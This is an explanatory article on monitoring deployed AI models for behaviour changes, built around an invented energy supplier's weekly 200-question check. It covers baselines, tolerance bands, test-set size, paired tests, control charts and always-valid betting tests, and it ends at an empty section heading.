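# Monitoring deployed AI models with fixed test sets and tolerance thresholds

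## What a scheduled check of a deployed model consists of

A scheduled check is a repeated test of an AI system that people are already using. The organisation responsible for the system keeps a set of tasks unchanged, runs the system on them at planned times, and compares the results with those it recorded when it approved the system. If new results fall outside the range the organisation set beforehand, a named person has to investigate. This is a form of post-deployment monitoring, a term that *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use.

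Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. The provider is the company that supplies the model, often over the internet, and the deployer is the business or public body that builds it into a product. A provider can change the model while the deployer's product looks the same from outside, so a test passed at launch is weak evidence of how the product behaves six months later.

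The running example is an energy supplier in Great Britain with an AI assistant for its customers. The supplier and its figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, the British energy regulator's page for consumers, mentions chatbots that handle enquiries, complaints and the choice of a tariff. The supplier rents its model from an outside provider. Before launch, the supplier's staff wrote 200 questions, put them to the assistant and judged 184 of the answers (92%) acceptable. Every Monday the supplier now puts the same 200 questions to the live assistant to find out whether it still answers as well as the approved version and, if not, whether the cause lies in the supplier's own software or with the provider.

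### Why the same service can behave differently

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. When a provider trains a model further or replaces it with a newer one, the weights change, and any answer may change too. The deployer's control over such changes depends largely on the model name it uses in its requests. Providers can switch some names to an updated model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates between June and November 2026 to the model behind the name "chat-latest". Other names refer to one version, and Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that neither the weights nor the configuration behind an existing name will change. Google makes a weaker commitment, saying that its "stable" models "usually don't change", and its documentation gives Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example. On 8 October 2026 Google began routing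 requests for that model to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so a deployer that stays on one version postpones the change and gains time to test the replacement.

The provider may also keep the model but round its weights so that each takes up, say, 8 or 4 bits of memory instead of 16. This is called quantisation, and it slightly shifts the model's predictions. The most likely next word usually stays the same, but where two words were almost equally likely, a small shift can turn a "yes" into a "no", and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

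The harness consists of the model's standing instructions, tools, memory handling and settings. Standing instructions are text that the model receives before every conversation, for instance about tone or forbidden topics. If the energy supplier adds a line asking for shorter answers, the assistant may stop mentioning the exit fee on a fixed tariff, even though the model itself is unchanged. The supplier controls that line, but providers run harnesses too. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how its hosted service for AI agents condenses long conversations by default, so customers who had altered nothing got the new behaviour.

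A deployed model's answers also depend on the servers that run it. A router sends each request to one of many machines, safety classifiers screen requests or answers for harmful content, and sampling logic picks the next word from the model's predictions. Anthropic states that updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour even when the model's name stays the same, and that they are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly. Bugs can also degrade a model. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed one in image encoding that had affected two of its models, and advised customers whose products take images to rerun their evaluations. The energy supplier's 200 written questions would not have detected that bug, even if its customers were sending in photographs of their meters.

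A scheduled check can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not why. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes the position of an ordinary user, who can send a request and read the reply but has no access to the weights or servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that providers rarely disclose updates in detail, so a deployer who notices a difference may be looking at new weights, a new safety policy, a server change or the normal randomness of the model's output.

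The check cannot detect a change in what people ask. Practitioners use the word "drift" both for a system that behaves differently over time and for inputs that differ over time, but the two need separate instruments. Suppose that 160 of the supplier's 200 questions concern bills and 40 concern switching tariff, and that customers at launch asked about the two subjects in the same proportion. The assistant answers 95% of the billing questions acceptably but only 80% of the tariff questions, which gives the 184 acceptable answers (152 plus 32) of the approval run. Then a price rise makes the news, and half of all customers ask about switching. The share of acceptable answers in real conversations falls to 87.5%, but the Monday check still correctly returns 92% because the assistant has not changed.

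### The parts of a check

**The task set.** Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a good task is one where two experts in the subject, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an answer. It also advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The energy supplier therefore needs questions that the assistant should answer as well as questions that it should pass to a member of staff, because an assistant that passes on everything could score well on a set containing only the second kind. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling a small frozen set with core workflows and failures that have already occurred. The supplier also has to freeze the data that the answers depend on. If a question asks what a customer will pay next month, the right answer depends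 on the tariff, so the set needs a test copy of the tariff table and some fictional customer accounts. As a result, the check doesn't cover errors in the live tariff table.

Chishti and colleagues recommend that the deployer log the model's name, the time of each run and the version of the model's instructions. The supplier should add the model's tools, its help documents and any adjustable settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Deployers used to lower the temperature to make runs more repeatable, but that option is disappearing. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and OpenAI does not let customers adjust it on GPT-6 Astra. When deployers cannot lower the temperature, two runs of an unchanged assistant will differ somewhat, and the check has to allow for that. Each question should start a new conversation so that one answer cannot influence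 the next.

The **baseline** is the set of results from the system at approval, with which later checks are compared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires that it come from running the production system itself through the same cases and scoring, not from old summary tables or remembered claims. A provider's published test scores can't replace it because they describe the model without the supplier's instructions and documents.

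A baseline should hold the verdict on every question as well as the total. Two runs can both score 92% and fail on entirely different questions, 16 in one and another 16 in the other, so that the verdict has changed on 32 of the 200. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure of this kind of movement:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

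Here *g* is the type of outcome that a version of the system chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person, and *D* is the probability that two successive versions choose differently. If one week the assistant passes on 12 of 200 questions that it used to answer, and treats the rest as before, *D* is 12/200, or 6%. The change may be an improvement, and *RADE* treats it as a reason to read those 12 cases. *D* doesn't change when an answer goes from right to wrong, so the supplier also needs a score for correctness.

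The **scoring rule** determines which answers are acceptable. A short program can check a quoted amount against the fictional account. Assessing whether an explanation is clear requires a person or a judge model, which is a second AI model that grades the first one's answers against written criteria. Judge models are cheap enough to use weekly, but Anthropic advises comparing their grades with those of human experts. Like any other model, a judge model can also change after release. If a supplier keeps the full text of its baseline answers, it can have a new judge regrade them to find out whether the assistant has changed or only the grading has.

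The rule must also specify how to score repeated attempts at a question. If the assistant gets a question right 90% of the time, it will get it right three times in a row only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). "Acceptable on average" and "acceptable every time" give different scores for the same behaviour, so the supplier must use the same one at approval and in every later check.

**The tolerance band.** Any result that differs from the baseline is a deviation. The tolerance band is the range of results that the supplier accepts without further action, and a result outside it is a breach. If 180 of the 200 answers are acceptable one Monday, the score of 90% is a deviation, but it is a breach only if it falls outside the band. A narrow band raises the false alarm rate, which is how often a check reports a breach when the system has not changed, while a wide band lowers the check's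 power, which is its chance of detecting a change of a stated size. A score above the band is also worth investigating, because an unexplained improvement is evidence that something has changed.

One band for the overall score is seldom enough. A dangerous answer about a gas leak would lower the supplier's total by half a percentage point, the same as a muddled answer about paper bills. Chishti and colleagues therefore group tests by risk and give each group its own limit. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex code, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations.

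Several frameworks tie testing to events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would rerun the test tasks whenever the model, instructions, tools or scoring program changes, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) would do so after every model update, however minor. This works for changes the deployer knows about. Catching other changes requires checks at regular intervals, and the length of the interval limits what they can catch. For example, a weekly check has only a three in seven chance of running during a three-day fault that begins at a random time. For this reason, *PRISM* (2026), a system for testing customer-service assistants, runs its full test set every day.

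A scheduled check needs someone responsible for acting when a result breaches its threshold. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) calls on energy companies to have clear lines of accountability and robust change control, and notes that their licences already require them to treat consumers fairly, whoever built the model. Australia's standard for AI in government agencies is more detailed. Under its *Statement 37*, agencies define severity levels, the triggers for each, whom to alert and how, and a table showing which component may need an update. *Statement 38* requires periodic testing after deployment and requires operators to understand when, why and how to intervene.

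In the supplier's case, the owner might be the head of customer service. The written response could start with running the 200 questions again and comparing the logged settings, then go on to restoring the old instructions or sending some topics to staff. A breach obliges the owner to investigate or make a decision, but does not by itself prove a fault. *PRISM* automates more of the response. It treats any test that newly fails as drift and drafts a repaired set of instructions for a human operator to review. If the system's output is random, a test can fail by chance, so this method will sometimes draft a repair when nothing is wrong.

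### One-off tests and live conversations

The supplier's approval run was a one-off test. Unlike later checks, such a test can find a failure before any customer has received a bad answer. One-off tests are also useful for choosing between two models. OpenAI recommends that, before moving to a new version, customers send representative requests to both the old and new versions and compare the replies. But the result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If a provider later changes something without changing the model's name, the supplier has no launch to delay and may not find out until the following Monday's check, after customers have already used the changed system.

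The other common method is to have staff or a judge model read a random sample of live conversations. This reveals cases nobody thought to include in the test set, such as a new government rebate, a customer who describes a meter fault in an unexpected way, or a misunderstanding that builds over ten messages. But real questions come without reference answers, which makes them harder to grade, and they contain personal details. Complaints are a worse guide than sampled conversations. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

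Comparing the two series of scores helps narrow down the cause of a drop. If live scores fall while the Monday result holds steady, the supplier should first suspect that customers are asking different things, or that the fault is in a part of the service that the 200 questions do not test. If both fall, the assistant itself has probably changed. A drop in the Monday result alone may be due to questions that customers rarely ask, a change in the judge model, or chance. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests alongside the permanent one. The supplier could take these requests from recent conversations, with personal details removed, but it should report their score separately, because if new questions were added to the original 200, the 92% figure would no longer refer to the same test.

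## How small a fixed test set can be

The energy supplier's staff spent time writing 200 questions, and the supplier pays to run and grade them every week. Whether it could use fewer depends on what it wants to conclude from the score. The supplier needs far more questions to estimate how well the assistant serves customers in general than to check whether the assistant still answers as it did at approval.

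### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose that the assistant would answer a share *p* of all possible customer questions acceptably, and that staff pick *n* of those questions at random. Each answer scores 1 or 0. A single score lies 1 − *p* above its mean with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the results are independent, the average of *n* scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's score and the true share:

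$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 92% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or 1.9 percentage points. On about 95% of such samples, the model would score within 3.8 points (1.96 standard errors) of its true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this kind of calculation for people who test language models.

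The error is larger when the pass rate is closer to 50%. Take a coding assistant that passes 58% of its tasks, and a company that wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 55%, while accepting a 5% false alarm rate on a single check. The score has to land more than 1.96 standard errors from 58% to count as a breach. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true fall must exceed this margin by another 0.84 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

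$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}100$$

independent tasks. Even this assumes that the company knows the 58% exactly. If the baseline is a score from another random sample, each of the two samples needs about 4,300 tasks. With the 50 tasks that one public coding tracker uses, the standard error at 58% is 7 points. The 5% also applies to one check only, and a company that checks every week will have more false alarms over a year.

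The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages approach as samples grow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this approximation for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when every answer is right. If the assistant passes all of 20 questions about gas leaks and power cuts, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

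Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software provides:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed pass rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the supplier's 184 out of 200, it runs from 87.4% to 95.0%, compared with 88.2% to 95.8% from the normal formula. The correction is slight for the whole set but large for the small groups of questions where a mistake matters most.

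### Sampling by task type and consequence

The simplest way to make a test set represent how a model is used is to draw questions at random from real enquiries, so that each subject appears about as often as users ask about it. Less common subjects then get fewer questions, so their scores are imprecise. For example, if a model passes 95% of 160 billing questions and 80% of 40 tariff questions, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for billing and 6.3 for tariffs.

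Stratified sampling fixes the number of questions of each type. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that takes equal numbers from every subject. If the supplier used 100 questions on each of its two subjects, the standard error for tariffs would fall to 4.0 points, while the one for billing would rise only to 2.2. The supplier would then estimate overall quality by weighting the two scores by their share of real enquiries (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%). The standard error of that weighted score is 1.9 points with either split, so the equal split measures tariff answers much more precisely with almost no loss of precision in the overall figure.

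Frequency is a poor guide to how many emergency questions to include. If one enquiry in 500 concerns a smell of gas, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. Staff therefore have to write these questions deliberately and, as with any high-risk group, score them separately. Even 20 emergency questions give limited assurance, because an assistant that mishandles 5% of emergencies would pass all 20 about 36% of the time. The supplier would need 59 questions to bring that chance below 5%.

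The standard error formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems made from templates, where each version changes the names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because a model that solves one version will usually solve the others. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only about half the time.

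A rule from survey research gives the approximate loss of precision when tasks share a source. If each source supplies *m* tasks, and results from the same source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the supplier's staff invented 40 customer accounts and wrote five questions about each, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor would be 3, so the 200 questions would be worth about 67 independent ones. The effect is smaller for other sources. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs from 12 code repositories, where the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 random ones.

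### Picking informative items

A set can also shrink if its authors keep only the questions that reveal most about a model. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes question *j* is

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The remaining number, *a*, is the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the results of many models that have already taken the full test.

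A question's Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much it helps to estimate a model's ability, where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's probability of passing it. The information is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. At equal discrimination, a question that a model passes half the time gives as much information as about 25 questions that it passes 99% of the time.

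Maia Polo and colleagues used this theory to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They built their method using results from three quarters of the 395 models they had data on. They grouped questions that called for similar abilities, took the most typical question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. Then they used the fitted statistical model to predict results on the questions they had left out. With 100 questions, their estimates for the remaining models differed from the full score by about 2 points on average. A plain average of 100 random questions would miss by about 3.8 points for a model that scores 65%. The method also worked on models released in the weeks around New Year 2024, after those used to build it.

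Later work found that estimates from small test sets can be less accurate for stronger models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the old ones, the *tinyBenchmarks* estimator had an average error of 3.3 points, against 4.8 for a plain average of random questions. They then built each method from the weaker half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The *tinyBenchmarks* error rose to 4.7 points, against 4.6 for the plain average, and the error of one regression method rose from 2.9 points to 13.6.

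Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, obtained smaller errors by improving how questions are chosen and how the full score is predicted. But their predictions tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and they advise against using the selected questions on models far outside the range of those used to select them. This is a serious limitation for a scheduled check, because the predicted score would understate how far a badly damaged assistant's score had fallen. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts scores on whole benchmarks, offers a partial remedy. For 27 newly released models, the median error fell from 9.2 with one known benchmark score to 2.6 with ten, and a few results from the new model helped more than data on additional older models.

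Many claims about small test subsets concern ranking models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, cut six safety benchmarks by 80% to 99.8% and still ranked models in nearly the same order of safety. But a subset can preserve the order of many models without measuring any one of them precisely, and a deployer monitoring one model needs to know whether its score has changed.

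Spagliardi and colleagues also discarded questions on which the models hardly ever differed. This makes sense for ranking models, but a scheduled check needs some of those questions. If every competent model tells a customer who smells gas to leave the building, the question doesn't help rank them, but a failure on it is strong evidence that something has broken. Maia Polo and colleagues expect their method to do worse on models that fail simple questions while passing hard ones, and a fault in a server or in the standing instructions could produce that pattern.

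In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in a simulated training run that the most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard as the model improved. They therefore choose each question based on the model's answers so far. On MMLU, this method gave steadier scores than random sampling while using one-fiftieth as many questions. But a changed assistant would then receive different questions from the approved one, so the supplier could no longer compare the two question by question.

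The supplier may not be able to use most of these methods, because they typically need results from many models on the full set (*Coresets Before Score Sets*, 2026), and nobody has run dozens of models on the supplier's private questions. The supplier can choose questions at random instead. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), random subsets ranked 66 models about as well as subsets chosen by comparing the questions' content, and better when the subsets were smallest. A sensible default for a private set is therefore to choose questions at random within each task type and add questions written specifically to cover emergencies.

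### Rerunning the same questions

The standard error of 1.9 points applies to a score on a fresh random sample of questions, but on Mondays the supplier reuses the same 200 questions it asked at approval. If staff happened to write an unusually hard set, it was equally hard both times, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between the two scores. If the assistant hasn't changed, only randomness in its answers or in the grading can make the scores differ.

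Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of variation. Item noise comes from which questions are in the set, and run noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. (Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise.) Their variances add up to the total. If question *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of passing on any one run, and the questions vary independently, the standard deviation between runs is

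$$SD_{run} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose that the assistant always passes 170 of the supplier's 200 questions, has a 70% chance of passing each of another 20, and never passes the last 10. It will pass 170 + 14 = 184 on average, or 92%. Only the 20 uncertain questions add to the variance in the number of passes. Each adds 0.7 × 0.3, for a total of 4.2, so the standard deviation is √4.2, or about 2 questions. The score therefore has a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, roughly half of the 1.9 points that the usual formula gives.

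The saving depends on how the failures are spread. If the assistant had a 92% chance of passing each question, its average would be the same, but the standard deviation between runs would be the full 1.9 points. A single baseline run can't distinguish these cases, so the supplier should run the approved version several times, preferably on different days to cover ordinary variation in the provider's servers, and record how often each question passes. This also protects against a lucky baseline. If a single approval run passed 17 of the 20 uncertain questions instead of 14, the supplier would record 93.5%, and an unchanged assistant would then seem to have got worse.

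The larger figure, 1.9 points, still applies to any claim about questions outside the set. In this example, item noise alone is 1.6 points (variances add, so 1.6² + 1.0² ≈ 1.9²), and rerunning the set does not reduce it. If the supplier tells its board that the assistant answers 92% of customers' questions acceptably, it should include the wider margin.

The same distinction applies to the size of a drop in the score. If a new instruction made the assistant fail six questions about exit fees that it had always passed, repeated runs would establish beyond reasonable doubt that its score on these 200 questions had dropped by 3 points. But if the 200 are a random sample of what customers ask, the Wilson interval for the share of all enquiries affected runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

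### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

A paired comparison compares two sets of results question by question. Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For two models that each pass about half the tasks, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the results lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for two different models, and different tasks are hard for each. When an unchanged assistant answers the same questions again, item noise cancels completely.

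The table below gives the corresponding figures for the supplier's 170, 20 and 10 questions. It assumes a 5% false alarm rate per check and a change that does not affect the run noise.

| Comparison | Standard deviation of the difference | Fall detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| A different random 200 questions each time, one run each | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Same questions, one baseline run and one new run | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
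| Same questions, ten baseline runs and one new run | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Same questions, ten baseline runs and four new runs | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

Extra baseline runs are a good investment, since the supplier pays for them once and uses them every Monday.

With only one run on each side, the supplier can use the exact McNemar test. The test ignores every question with the same verdict both times and counts the rest as lost (a pass that became a failure) or gained (a failure that became a pass). If nothing has changed, each of these remaining questions is equally likely to be lost or gained. Suppose the score falls from 184 to 178. With six questions lost and none gained, the chance of a result at least this bad is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. With eight lost and two gained it is 5.5%, and with 16 lost and ten gained it is 16%. The scores are the same in all three cases, but only the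 first probability is below the usual 5% limit.

In the supplier's example, an unchanged assistant would get a different verdict on about eight questions from one run to the next, with roughly four new failures and four new passes. *PRISM*'s rule of treating any newly failed test as drift would therefore raise an alarm on almost every run.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies the one-sided McNemar test to models that engineers have optimised to run more efficiently, and reports detecting losses of accuracy as small as 0.3%. Detecting a loss that small takes at least about 1,700 questions, because the result only gets below the 5% limit with at least five lost questions and none gained, and five is 0.3% of about 1,700. The warning about small samples also applies if the supplier wants an interval for the size of the change. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, all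 the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for paired results were too narrow on small sets, so they recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two sets of answers.

Run noise is larger for AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task and can act differently at each one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses. The same system's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Bjarnason et al.'s power analysis found that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

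A deployer with money for more answers can spend it on reruns or on new questions. Four runs of 200 questions and one run of 800 similar questions both produce 800 answers and reduce the supplier's run noise to about 0.5 points. The larger set also halves the item noise, from 1.6 points to 0.8, and covers more subjects. But staff must write 600 more questions and agree on what counts as a good answer to each, whereas a rerun needs only computing and grading. If the supplier mainly wants to know whether the assistant has changed on the subjects already in the set, rerunning is the cheaper choice.

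## Setting the alarm when a check is repeated

With a 5% false alarm rate, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of sending the energy supplier's staff to investigate an assistant that hasn't changed. The supplier runs a check every Monday, so it averages 2.6 false alarms a year. If the results are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.95⁵², or about 7%.

Checking more often with the same threshold causes more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what the paper describes as common industry practice, repeating a 5% significance test on the latest results each time a new one arrives. This raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. After a few such alarms, staff would have good reason to ignore later ones.

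### Shewhart control limits

The simplest way to reduce false alarms from repeated checks is to widen the tolerance band. Factories have long used the Shewhart chart, which plots each result against fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean. With three-standard-deviation limits, a normally distributed result falls below the lower limit by chance only 0.135% of the time, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a page from the American standards institute NIST.

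The supplier's baseline is 92%, and an unchanged assistant's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, so a lower limit three standard deviations below the baseline is 89%. With this limit, a false alarm occurs once in 741 weeks on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year drops from 93% to about 7%.

The disadvantage is that faults take longer to detect. Suppose a fault lowers the assistant's true pass rate on these questions to 90%. The limit is then one standard deviation below the new mean, so the score falls below it in about 16% of weeks. The average wait is about six weeks (1/0.16), and one such fault in eight would go unnoticed for 12 weeks. These figures treat the score as continuous, although a score on 200 questions moves in half-point steps. If the fall came from four questions that now always fail, an exact calculation gives an 11% chance of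 an alarm each week and an average wait of nine weeks.

The limits depend on an accurate baseline. If the baseline came out too high by chance, at 93.5%, the limit would be 90.5%, and an unchanged assistant would breach it in 6.7% of weeks instead of 0.135%.

### The cumulative sum chart

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest score, so five Mondays in a row at 90% raise no alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls:

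$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{\mu_0 - x_t}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

Here *x* is the week's score, *μ₀* is the baseline and *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. Subtracting the allowance *k* every week keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum *S* never goes below zero. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the user wants to catch. Among charts with the same average time between false alarms, a chart with this *k* detects that shift fastest. For a fall of 2 points, the supplier sets *k* to 1, so each week adds 91 minus the score to the sum. If the scores on four Mondays are 90.5%, 91%, 89.5% and 90%, the sums are 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0. With *h* at 2.52, the chart raises an alarm in the fourth week, although no score was below 89%.

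That value of *h* gives the CUSUM chart the same false alarm rate as the supplier's Shewhart chart. The table compares the average number of weeks to an alarm, assuming normally distributed scores and a cumulative sum of zero when the fault begins.

| True pass rate | Shewhart limit at 89% | CUSUM (*k* = 1, *h* = 2.52) |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (no change) | about 740 | about 740 |
| 91% | 44 | 14 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
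| 89% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 87% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The CUSUM chart is much better at detecting small falls and slightly worse at detecting large ones. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* says that users often run both charts for this reason, though the supplier would then have to widen the limits a little to keep the same overall false alarm rate. The chapter also describes restarting the sum at half of *h* instead of zero after a repair, so that the chart detects a failed repair sooner. In the chapter's example, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 checks to 430.

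Small falls in the pass rate take many answers to detect with any chart. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM on pass/fail results to monitor companies that host language models, and notes that the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the fall. A fall half as large therefore takes about four times as many answers to detect.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

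A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm, because its design fixes only the average time until that happens. Other tests limit the chance of ever raising one. They rest on a betting score, which works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with £1 and each Monday bets that the score will be below 92%, at odds that are fair if the assistant hasn't changed. Each week's result multiplies the money by

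$$e_t = 1 + \lambda_t\,(0.92 - x_t)$$

where *x* is the score as a fraction and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the score. Li uses bets of this form. With *λ* at 10, a score of 90% multiplies the money by 1.2, and a score of 93% multiplies it by 0.9. If the assistant still averages 92%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no way to grow rich except by luck. Ville's inequality limits that luck:

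$$\Pr(\text{the money ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha$$

If the supplier raises an alarm at £20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the check, whether staff look weekly or hourly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) used simulations to compare this betting method with an ordinary one, each with a 10% error limit. Both stayed within the limit when applied once. When recomputed as data arrived, the ordinary method quickly exceeded the limit, but the betting method did not.

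This protection can make detection slow. At a steady 90%, the bet above takes 17 weeks to turn £1 into £20. It is cautious because it requires no assumptions about how scores vary. If the supplier assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, it can use the multiplier *e*^(2(91 − *x*)), with *x* now in percent. A score of 90% then multiplies the money by 7.4, so two such weeks are enough to pass £20. But a score of 92% divides the money by 7.4, so each week at 92% before the fault adds about a week to the delay.

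Starting a new test each week and raising an alarm when any test reaches £20 removes that delay but weakens the guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) gives both guarantees for monthly checks of mortgage models. A test with one fixed start has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a restarted test guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. The CUSUM chart is also a restarted test, and its limit of 2.52 is equivalent to raising an alarm when the best of the restarted bets reaches about £154.

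Newer work applies these tests to live conversations, where human grades are expensive. The method, prediction-powered inference, has a judge model grade many answers and uses a few human grades to correct its bias:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average grade on *N* answers that no person has read. The second is the average difference between the human grade *y* and the judge's grade *f* on *n* answers that have both. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the unread answers. On 50 others, it passes 48 and the supplier's staff pass 46. The judge's pass rate on those 50 is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 91%.

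Combining machine grades with human grades has so far made alarms only modestly faster. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model with one human grade and 15 machine grades at each step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate since the start passed the accepted limit at step 280. The combined method, with a false alarm allowance of 25%, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human grades alone.

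GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for an open-source statistics library, simulates a weekly check on how often an assistant invents facts. Over 50 weeks with no change in the error rate, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the always-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the error rate began to climb after week 15, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55% and the limit was 30%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) explain in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* that such a monitor averages over the whole history, so a long good period hides a recent fault. They suggest averaging over recent weeks only.

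If the supplier has measured a fixed test set's run noise, a CUSUM chart is the better default. Always-valid tests suit cases where a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as a formal complaint to the provider, or where nobody knows how the scores vary. They can also help monitor the judge model. Li had judges regrade a fixed set of answers that humans had already graded, and applied a betting score to the gap between the judge and human grades. This detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs. A relative of the CUSUM chart, set to the same limit on false alarms, caught one real change only 8% of the time.

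### Has it changed, or changed by more than the supplier accepts?

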